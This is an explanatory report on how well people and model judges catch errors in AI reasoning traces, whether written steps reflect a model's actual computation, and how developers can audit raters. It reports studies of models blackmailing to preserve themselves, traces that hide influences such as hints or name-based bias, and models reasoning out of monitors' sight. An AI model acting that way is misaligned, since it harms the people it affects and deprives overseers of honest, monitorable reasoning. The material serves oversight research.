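Park and colleagues gave six models the same traces and question as the human workers. The models also had the most trouble finding missing steps, even though models don't get tired and can read every line. They caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the invented details, and only 30–68% of the missing steps.

A further test varied the instructions for the models but not for the human workers. With the generic question, a model judge caught 31% of omissions. With definitions of the three error types, it caught 79%, with no more false alarms than before (20% of clean traces). When told specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the clean traces and was worse at finding the other two error types than it had been with the definitions. The definitions would be easy to try with human raters, but they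 only help with errors that the developer has already thought of.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning helps a model judge an answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered factual questions and got 23.2% right. Other models, and Qwen3-8B itself, then judged the answers with and without the reasoning. The percentages below are calculated from the published rates.

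| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge became much more likely to accept wrong answers. The stronger one used the reasoning to catch most of the wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also began rejecting nearly half of the right ones. It may have found real flaws in the reasoning behind those right answers. Rejecting them for that reason would be a mistake when judging answers, but a judge used for process supervision should reject flawed reasoning even when the answer is right.

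When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers, all the judges accepted more of them after seeing its reasoning. Tu and colleagues think the reasoning looked plausible even when the answer was wrong. So a judge that isn't swayed by weak reasoning may still accept a wrong answer if the reasoning is better written.

In another test, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the earth takes to orbit the sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% when the irrelevant statements came at the beginning, and 39.2% when they came at the end. The answers hadn't changed, so the drop came from how the reasoning read. The judges had to give verdicts without reasoning first, and they might do better if they could check the steps. A model judge can add to human ratings, but agreement between the two isn't independent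 confirmation, because both may have missed the same omission or been swayed by the same polished paragraph.

### How far the figures carry over

These experiments may understate or overstate how well professional raters catch errors. Park and colleagues' workers read one trace each, had no training, and finished in a median of 6.8 minutes. A trained labeller who has to give a verdict on every step should catch more. But researchers plant errors that are clear enough to verify, usually one per trace, and a model's own errors may be subtler or spread over several steps. Moral verdicts are also a hard test because the reader can't check them against anything, though policy forecasts and research plans share that difficulty.

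The experiments also give developers reasons both for and against showing raters the answer. Raters seem to find mistakes more easily when they can see it. But in Park and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to miss a planted error when the verdict looked right, which is when step labels are most needed.

The table gives people's detection rates and the most promising remedy for each kind of error. The experiments with error definitions used model judges, so the effect of these definitions on people is still unknown.

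| Error | How often people caught it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% overall, 55% when the verdict matched the label | Definitions of the error types, which raised a model judge's rate from 75% to 98% |
| Invented detail | 66% overall, 51% when the verdict matched the label | The same definitions, which raised the rate from 82% to 99% |
| Missing step | 39% overall, 31% when the verdict matched the label | The same definitions, which raised the rate from 31% to 79%; a further instruction to check for missing premises raised it to 90% but added many false alarms |
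| One wrong step in a short solution | 95.5% in plain steps, 57.1% in a plan and its execution | Plain, legible steps |
| A believable conclusion that doesn't follow | 33%, against 94% when the conclusion was unbelievable | Asking raters to name the premises a step relies on (untested); stricter instructions made little difference |
| A wrong answer to a technical question | About 32% among students of the subject | A reference solution, or a rater who can solve the problem |

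## Whether the written steps are the ones the model used

A rater who catches every error in a model's written reasoning may still not know how the model reached its answer, because most of the computation never appears in the text.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. On a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input, so a written step can affect what comes next. But a step can also have no effect, and the text may look the same either way. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by deleting or replacing part of a trace, or adding a hint to the question, and checking whether the model then writes something different.

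### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy and colleagues used deletion to find out whether readers can tell which steps influence later ones. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school arithmetic problems and split the traces into sentences. Let $q$ be the problem and $M$ the sentence the model writes next. Sentence $s_t$ depends on an earlier sentence $s_c$ if

$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

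where $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. In other words, the researchers removed one sentence, left all the others in place and had the model write the next sentence again. Another language model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Scores of 2 or less counted as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers left out everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the scoring.

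Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences. Exactly one of the four would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed target would begin.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options were roughly these:

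- A: Okay, James is doing sprints.
- B: The problem says he runs three sprints three times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- C: Let me break this down step by step.
- D: First, let's understand the components.

The correct answer is C, though B looks right because it contains the number that the target repeats. The model can do without B because the problem, which the researchers never deleted, also gives the length of a sprint. Without C, the model starts a sentence about what it should find first.

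The readers averaged 29%, only just better than guessing, and their individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Readers with a scientific or technical background did no better than the others, nor did those who already knew about reasoning traces, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers picked the same sentence, but that sentence was right on only 10 of them. Guessing would get at least 10 of those 25 right about one time in fourteen. Here, too, agreement between raters is poor evidence that they are right.

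Readers' accuracy also differed greatly between the models. They were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% of the time on Qwen's. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so their intuitions seem to have misled them on Qwen's traces.

### What the deletion test measures

This test may measure wording more than reasoning. Levy and colleagues had the models always write their most probable next word, so that random variation couldn't explain a change. But this makes the test exaggerate some small effects and miss some large ones. Suppose a model is 51% likely to continue with "Wait" and 49% likely to continue with "Therefore", and a deletion reverses the two figures. The test records a completely different sentence, although each probability moved by only two points. If another deletion lowers the probability of the target from 95% to 55%, the model still writes the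 target and the test records no influence.

Something like this may have happened in a question about the price of 16 glasses. The trace works out a total of $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that mattered was the first one, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model went on to state the total. Most readers chose the sentence that calculated the discounted price. Perhaps a casual opening makes a model more likely to question itself later, but few people would call that opening a step in the reasoning.

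The model can also regenerate a deleted sentence. In another question, Carla's computer restarts during a download, and the target sentence asks whether she loses her progress. Most readers picked the sentence that describes the restart. The correct answer was a sentence proposing to break the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote a close copy in the target's place. The model may well have asked about Carla's progress a sentence or two later, but the test measured only the next sentence.

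Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a method that avoids some of these problems. They had a model write 100 continuations from a given sentence and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept those in which the model had put a sentence with a different meaning in its place. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final answers in the two sets:

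$$\sum_a P_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. If there are only two possible answers and the sentence raises the chance of the right one from 50% to 90%, its importance is 0.51. If it raises the chance from 50% to 52%, its importance is 0.0008, so a tiny shift no longer counts as a complete change.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces on hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked affected the final answer more than calculations did. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because the model needs the calculation to get the answer, but once it has settled on a plan it will nearly always do the calculation. So there is more than one defensible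 way to decide which step mattered, and a rater can't know which one a researcher has in mind.

The finding about plans also makes the answer to the sprint question less strange, since "Let me break this down step by step" is a kind of planning sentence. But Bogdan and colleagues measured effects on the final answer, using problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Levy and colleagues used problems that their models always solved, so most of their deletions probably changed the reasoning but not the final answer.

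The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people can't predict what deleting a sentence will do, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model got its answer. Someone who gets the sprint question wrong may still see that the model multiplied three by three by sixty. That still gives developers no reason to trust raters on faithfulness, because people didn't do well on any version of the task in these experiments.

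### Reasons that do nothing, and influences that go unmentioned

A trace can mislead a rater by giving a reason that had little effect on the model's decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines an invented scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a confession of motive. The researchers had the models rewrite each trace from that point until nothing similar appeared anywhere in it. This took only about one to four attempts, and the models' decisions hardly changed (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A rater who marked down only the sentences about survival would therefore have penalised the wrong ones.

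Tests that use unnatural edits can make a trace look less influential than it is. Macar and colleagues also tried to stop the models from blackmailing by adding sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect. When the researchers picked suitable sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail. Levy and colleagues' deletions may have the same weakness as the unnatural edits, because they leave a text that the model might never have written.

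A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers often study this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B, when B is wrong. If the model then chooses B more often but its trace never mentions the professor, the trace has omitted a cause. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces of this kind and cut each one off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. They gave the same model each fragment with the question, but without the hint, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

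The hint's influence is hard to catch by labelling steps, because there was usually no single step where the reasoning went wrong. The hint affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A rater can judge the written steps, but is unlikely to notice that the model would normally have stopped to reconsider at a given point.

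The same problem arises in hiring. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and changed only the name on the CV to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Traces in such tests almost never mention race or sex, but the name changed which considerations came up, and this helped explain the bias in the decisions. One common reason for rejection was that the candidate was overqualified, which a rater reading a single trace may well find reasonable. The bias shows only when someone compares many traces for the same CV under different names.

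How often models mention a hint depends on the model, the kind of hint and the part of the output. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These are extreme cases, but they are a good reason to show raters the trace rather than the explanation given with the answer. Models from every family were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

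*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that traces like these, which omit a hint, may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If so, the hint should appear when the model writes several traces for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, one small model mentioned it in at least one of 16 traces almost 90% of the time, though other models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra traces made little difference. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't much help a rater, who usually sees one trace and can't tell what others would have mentioned.

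### Clear traces and useful traces

People can also feel that they understand a model's reasoning when the model didn't write it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace for questions about which events overlapped in time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the first kind. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were summaries and explanations of the DeepSeek-R1 traces. A program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts from the passage. The researchers trained four small models on each kind and asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples on a five-point scale.

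| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" | Mental demand (lower is easier) | Accuracy of the models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 3.46 | 4.65 | Best for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
| Facts picked out by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | Worse than summaries and explanations |

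People liked the program's traces best, but these were among the worst for training. Deliberately incorrect traces also did badly. People gave the program's traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no model had reasoned that way. Raters' sense that a trace explains the answer is therefore not evidence that the model used those steps.

The experiment doesn't show that clarity harms training. DeepSeek-R1's traces are long and contain false starts and checks, so a model that imitates them may learn habits that a short list of facts can't teach. Each participant also saw only one kind of trace, so none of them compared different kinds. And Bhambri and colleagues used the traces as examples to imitate, whereas process supervision rewards a model for the steps raters approve of. The experiment still gives developers a reason to keep the trace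 a model learns from separate from the explanation a user reads, and not to treat ratings of the explanation as ratings of the trace.

### Reasoning that is never written down

In 2026, researchers became more worried that models would stop writing down much of their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this indirectly by measuring how well a model reasons without a written trace and how well it can control what its trace shows. Models reason better without a trace when the base model (the model before any training as an assistant) has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its trace. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect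 but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

The evidence on control has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI called models' poor control over their traces good news and reported that control decreased with more training after the base model. The later finding about reinforcement learning suggests the opposite, so a developer shouldn't assume that a result from one generation of models holds for the next.

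Much of the debate was about OpenAI's Astra. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each word. Such a model can do more before it needs to write anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

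Traces are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring them for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. They should also be most informative on problems the model can't solve without writing out steps. If so, Levy and colleagues tested readers where traces matter least, on arithmetic that the models always got right. But fewer problems need a trace as models improve, so a developer who found last year that written steps affected the answers would have to test the current model again.

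### When it matters

Faithfulness matters little when the written argument is the product. A mathematician can establish that a proof is valid by checking every line, without knowing how the model found it. The same is largely true of best-of-N selection, where a developer chooses among finished solutions. If solutions with sound steps are more often right, the developer can choose by the steps, whether or not the model used them.

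Approval in advance also depends less on faithfulness, because the supervisor judges a proposed action and may never see the reasoning. Faithfulness matters again if the supervisor can't assess the action and relies on the model's explanation for it, as the auditor of the aeroplane design might do with the email about bolts.

When a model makes decisions about people, its written argument should be sound and should also be the actual basis for the decision. A rejected candidate has a legitimate complaint if the name on the CV changed the decision, even if every sentence in the trace is true and relevant. Better raters won't solve this, but a developer can test for it by changing the name, running the model again many times and comparing the decisions.

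Faithfulness matters most when a developer wants approval of the steps to change how a model thinks. If the approved steps don't affect the answer, training can improve the writing without much changing how the model reaches its answers. How such training affects traces is a further problem, though *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) found that one kind, which rewards traces for being informative about the output, made them more relevant to the final answer. Raters can't tell by reading a trace whether its steps affect the answer. To test this, the developer has to have the model continue a sample of traces with and without the approved steps and see whether the answers change.

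## Testing a set of judgments before relying on it

A developer can find out how well raters judge reasoning by giving them traces whose flaws the developer already knows. The test has six steps and takes several hundred traces. It should use the same instructions and the same kind of rater as the real project, and the developer should run it before buying labels in bulk. (It also needs repeating during training, which changes the traces.)

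The steps below test whether raters can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. They don't cover faithfulness, which readers can't judge from the text.

### 1. Build an audit set

An audit set is a sample of tasks whose right answers or errors the testers know but the raters don't. The tasks should be the same kind as those in the real project, because success on one problem is a weak predictor of success on the next, as Marcoci and colleagues found with novices.

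Raters should not be able to tell which traces belong to the audit set, or they will take more care over those. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, six volunteers read traces and said whether the model had changed its approach partway through. They first practised on a short set with immediate feedback. The researchers then showed them the traces in random order, withheld the model's name and whether its answer was right, and mixed in hidden items with known labels. The researchers reviewed the work of any volunteer who fell below thresholds set in advance.

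Some of the material for an audit set already exists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors. But the datasets concentrate on errors that make the final conclusion wrong, which an answer key would catch. An audit set for process supervision also needs trace errors, meaning flawed reasoning that still reaches the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo et al., 2026) provides 1,001 mathematics solutions with such errors.

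### 2. Plant errors among clean traces

If an audit set contains only errors that somebody noticed, it leaves out the ones that are hard to notice, and raters will look more accurate than they are. Testers can avoid this by planting errors, because they know about every planted error without having to find it.

The errors should be of several types. Sun and colleagues used four. They deleted a fact from the problem, so that the solution relied on a number the problem no longer gave; shuffled the steps; removed an essential step; or had a model write a circular argument. One circular solution concerns a boy who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states, correctly, that there must be 20 trucks, but doesn't work this out. GPT 6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation that it doesn't contain.

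Sun and colleagues also had 195 American adults grade solutions to school arithmetic problems. They gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions. They marked down 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, but did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step. Developers should report each type of error separately, because a weakness like this can't be seen in the 74.5% average.

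Someone also has to check the planted errors. After each edit, Park and colleagues had a model confirm that the trace now contained the intended error and no other. Two people then examined 120 altered traces of all three types and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%. Without such a check, a rater who correctly accepts a trace after a harmless deletion would be marked as missing an error.

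It's also worth asking raters where the flaw is. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on supervising AI checks whether judges reject flawed solutions, and much less checks whether they found the real problem. Lim and colleagues had volunteers pick the faulty step and then choose the type of error from five options, three of which were never the right choice. That design makes it easy to spot a rater who objects for a bad reason.

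The planted errors and the clean traces together give two rates, and neither means much alone. Take the workers in Park and colleagues' experiment, who reported an error in 69.0% of traces with a contradiction, 39.4% of traces with an omission and 15.5% of clean traces. The sensitivity index $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, the same measure as for the syllogisms, combines the two rates. Here $H$ is the share of flawed traces that raters flag and $F$ is the share of clean traces they flag. For contradictions and omissions respectively,

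$$d' = 0.50 - (-1.02) \approx 1.5, \qquad d' = -0.27 - (-1.02) = 0.75.$$

The usual assumption is that raters' impressions of clean and flawed traces follow two normal curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a rater with a $d'$ of 1.5 who sees a flawed trace beside a clean one will pick out the flawed one about 86% of the time. A rater with a $d'$ of 0.75 will do so 70% of the time.

The index $d'$ is useful because raters can raise their detection rate just by objecting more often. On the same assumption, the workers could have caught 69% of the omissions too, but only by flagging about 40% of the clean traces. If new instructions raise the detection rate but leave $d'$ unchanged, the raters have become stricter but no better at telling flawed traces from clean ones.

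What a developer most wants to know is how many errors remain after the raters have finished. That depends on how common errors were to begin with. Suppose 20% of traces contain the error in question and the others are clean. Out of 1,000 traces:

| | Contradictions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 200 × 0.690 = 138 | 200 × 0.394 ≈ 79 |
| Flawed and passed | 62 | 121 |
| Clean and flagged | 800 × 0.155 = 124 | 124 |
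| Clean and passed | 676 | 676 |
| Share of passed traces that are flawed | 62 / 738 ≈ 8% | 121 / 797 ≈ 15% |
| Share of flagged traces that are flawed | 138 / 262 ≈ 53% | 79 / 203 ≈ 39% |

In general, if a share $p$ of traces is flawed,

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-H)}{p(1-H) + (1-p)(1-F)}.$$

Reading the traces lowers the share with an omission only from 20% overall to 15% among those that pass. Of the 203 objections, 124 are to clean traces, so a reward model trained on these labels would learn from more wrong objections than right ones. The share among passed traces also depends on how common omissions are, and would be 42% if half of all traces contained one. A developer therefore needs experts to estimate the real rate from a sample.

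In the table's terms, a rater who passed every trace would judge 800 of the 1,000 correctly, but would be useless as a supervisor because they would catch no errors. The workers would judge about 814 correctly when the errors were contradictions and about 755 when they were omissions. A developer who reports only overall accuracy could easily miss that, on omissions, the workers score lower than a rater who passes everything.

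### 3. Hide the answer from half of the raters

Next, the developer randomly divides the raters into two groups and tells only one group the correct answer. Both groups rate the same traces. The difference between their ratings measures how much knowing the answer affects how raters judge the reasoning.

To measure how knowing the answer affects ratings, the developer should compare the two groups' gaps in approval between traces with right answers and traces with wrong ones. Suppose the raters who know the answer approve 80% of the traces with right answers and 30% of those with wrong ones, a gap of 50 points, while the raters who don't know it approve 65% and 45%, a gap of 20 points. Knowing the answer then widened the gap by 30 points. Comparing the groups' average ratings would miss this effect, because with equal numbers of each kind of trace, both groups approve 55% overall.

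Some of those 30 points may be justified, at least in mathematics, where a wrong answer proves that some step is wrong. Planted errors in traces with right answers are therefore the most informative part of this comparison, because the answer gives no hint of the error. If raters catch fewer of these errors when they know the answer, knowing it makes their labels worse. Sun and colleagues' figures of 74.5% and 80.3% can't show whether this happens, because their solutions with right answers contained different kinds of error from those with wrong answers. A test has to keep the trace and the error the same and change only whether the rater knows the answer.

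Hiding the answer takes some care because most traces end with one. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five annotators read the same 402 pieces of model reasoning. They saw only the question and the reasoning, not the final answer, whether it was correct, which model had written it, or the verdicts of model judges.

Raters may also have an answer in mind already, so the developer should ask for it before they read the trace. Studies of AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, have started to do this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The second figure alone would look poor, and nobody could say whether the debate had helped. (Judges also improved on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0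 that is no evidence of a real effect.)

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims about the disease rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single AI system that argued for the right answer half the time. A developer who expects raters to have strong views on a subject, such as public policy, could also recruit from both sides and check whether the two groups flag the same steps.

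### 4. Change the presentation and keep the content

The developer then makes several versions of the same trace that differ in tone, length or format, and gives each version to different raters. If the content is the same, any difference in the ratings is an estimate of how much a model could raise its ratings by changing its style.

Keeping the content fixed is the hard part. Park and colleagues changed only words that express certainty, and the versions differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words). Lim and colleagues generated each of their six formats with a different prompt and acknowledge that length, wording and detail varied along with the layout. Their results show how people did with those particular solutions, but to isolate the effect of layout, a developer should take one finished trace and rearrange it. To test the effect of length, the developer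 can add sentences that restate earlier ones. A second person should then confirm that the versions make the same claims.

A step's tone shouldn't affect raters' judgments, except when it conveys real uncertainty. When a model writes "perhaps" about something that is uncertain, the word is part of the content, and a rater is right to prefer that version. A test for the effect of tone is therefore easier to interpret on steps that are plainly true or false, such as arithmetic.

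A developer should test the confident and hedged versions of each trace both with and without a planted error. This shows whether confidence makes raters more lenient, so that they object less to all confident traces, or worse at spotting errors, so that they object less only to the flawed ones. Detecting these effects can take many ratings. In Park and colleagues' experiment, raters objected to hedged traces about ten percentage points more often than to confident ones. A developer needs about 390 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

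### 5. Compare the raters with experts who have more time

Planted errors test raters only on mistakes the developer thought of. To test them on other mistakes, the developer gives experts a sample of unaltered traces, with no time limit and with reference solutions where they exist, and checks how often the ordinary raters reach the same verdicts. The experts should also get some of the planted errors, so the developer can measure how often they miss mistakes too.

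Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of comparison between non-experts and experts in 2021, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and called it "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, using any tools except the experts' help, and the experts judge the outcome at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then assess. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if models surpass all human experts, except that experts can still check whether they succeeded.

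Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions, first while chatting with an unreliable model, then alone on different questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other was about a roughly 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to read.

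| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, and they closed roughly half of the gap to the experts. However, each result comes from only four people. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help, since someone who outperforms the model can't represent a non-expert. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which is impossible in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

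The encouraging result has not held up well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly after longer conversations with the model. They suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works when people know things the model doesn't, but it involves no skill at judging the model's reasoning and stops working as models learn more.

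Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, chosen so that participants would know little and the model would be right 75% of the time. In the first, 192 people questioned a model and were then right 71% of the time, slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answer. In the second, 106 freelancers read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They were right about 74% of the time, and those who also got a model-written list of points to check did no better. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

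Ten other people did the same research without seeing any model's answer and averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers, with scores of about 90% and 88%, and another scored 50%. A sample of ten is weak evidence about averages, but the spread in scores is a good reason to record each rater's results as well as the group's.

The second experiment suggests that giving ordinary raters more time in step 5 may only make them surer of what they already believed, so the comparison group needs expertise as well as time. It also supports collecting raters' verdicts before they see the model's conclusion.

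Multiple-choice questions are very different from research plans. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied sandwiching to software design, where a non-expert guides a model in writing a specification. An expert who did not help write it then judges how well it matches what the user wanted. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that where true experts are scarce, researchers could take people who are able to do the task and give them too little time or withhold some of the facts. The five-minute limit on the story worked this way. Similarly, raters could judge a summary of a trial after reading only the trial's abstract, while the comparison group reads the full report.

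### 6. Relate ratings to results within levels of difficulty

Finally, the developer checks whether traces with higher ratings lead to better results. An overall correlation can mislead, because easy problems tend to get both better reasoning and higher ratings. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. Raters approve 90% of the traces on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, and the answers are right in the same proportions. Within each half, the raters choose which traces to approve at random. The overall correlation between approval and right answers is still 0.38, although the raters can't tell good traces from bad ones on problems of the same difficulty.

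Ratings like these would be useless for best-of-N selection, which chooses among solutions to the same problem. The developer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for easy, medium and hard problems or, better, have raters compare several traces for each problem.

Such correlations need a lot of data. For a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ traces, the usual method first transforms $r$ so that its sampling error is nearly normal:

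$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

It then converts the two limits back into correlations. With $r = 0.3$ and $n = 200$, the limits are $0.310 \pm 0.140$, or 0.170 and 0.449, which convert to correlations of about 0.17 and 0.42.

| Traces | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 800 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

Two hundred traces are enough to show that the ratings carry some information, but too few to show whether they carry a little or a fair amount. If the developer splits the traces evenly into four levels of difficulty, each level has 50 traces and an interval that nearly reaches zero. Collecting ten ratings of each trace makes the average rating less noisy, but the sample is still only 200 traces.

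The same arithmetic applies to planted errors. With 100 clean traces and 100 with omissions, each rated once, a $d'$ of 0.75 has an interval of about 0.4 on either side. This is just enough to distinguish the raters from people who are guessing. A developer would need several times as many traces to detect an improvement from 0.75 to 1.0 after new instructions.

### Why agreement can't replace these tests

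Agreement between raters can rise while their labels get worse, so measuring it can't replace these tests. Developers will be tempted to report agreement alone, because having two people rate the same traces costs much less. At the published rates, two workers who judge independently would agree on about 52% of the traces with an omission, since both would flag 16% and both would pass 37%. If the developer tells raters not to worry about gaps in the reasoning, they will agree on nearly all of those traces but catch almost none of the omissions.

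Raters' confidence doesn't help much either. Bowman and colleagues combined their four participants' answers to each question, weighting each answer by how sure the person was. The combined confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, and 81% of those answers were right. It reached 99% on 89 of the story questions, and 88% of those answers were right. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would still keep quite a few wrong ones, and more votes from the same kind of rater would not reveal which they were.

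Agreement is still worth tracking, because a sudden drop is an easy-to-notice sign that something is wrong. A developer needs the audit set to tell whether steady agreement is a good sign.

### When nobody knows the result

For long-range forecasts and research plans, steps 1 and 6 seem impossible because the testers don't know the result either. Planted errors and changes of presentation still work. For example, a tester can delete a step from a policy forecast without knowing how the policy will turn out. For everything else, the developer needs substitutes, each of which depends on an assumption.

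A developer can store the ratings and collect the results as they arrive, relying in the meantime on forecasts that resolve within months. This assumes that questions with early results resemble those with late ones, and that next year's models will write traces like this year's. Using old questions with known results avoids the wait, but only if the raters don't know the results and the model's training data doesn't include them. A model trained on the results may write a trace whose good judgment comes from hindsight.

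Results are also a noisy standard for checking judgments of forecasts, because a sound argument can end in a wrong prediction. Suppose half of the traces are sound, and that sound traces lead to right predictions 70% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. Even a perfect rater's verdicts would then correlate with the results at only 0.20, and a developer would need nearly 190 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing that this rater does better than guessing. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the raters are bad, and the developer should compare it with what a perfect rater could achieve.

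The developer can also test raters on parts of the task that do have answers. In the plan about iron supplements, a tester can check whether the model copied each trial's numbers correctly and whether its calculation follows from them. This approach assumes that a plan is sound if its parts are sound. One problem is that small errors accumulate. If raters leave a mistake in 2% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, about a third of 20-step plans will contain at least one. Omissions are a more serious problem. If the model never looked for trials that found harmful side effects, raters could judge every part perfectly and still miss the omission, because there is no step for them to check.

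The remaining substitute is to test raters on easier tasks of the same kind, assuming that those who can judge these can also judge harder ones. This assumption is the most doubtful, because even Zheng and colleagues' expert raters agreed less as the mathematics problems got harder. But a developer can partly test it by measuring how fast detection rates fall across three or four levels of difficulty. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of this kind, with harder problems as well as more capable models. If the rates fall steadily, the developer has some basis for guessing the rate at the next level. The guess becomes unsafe once raters can no longer solve the problems themselves, because until then they may have been checking the reasoning against their own.

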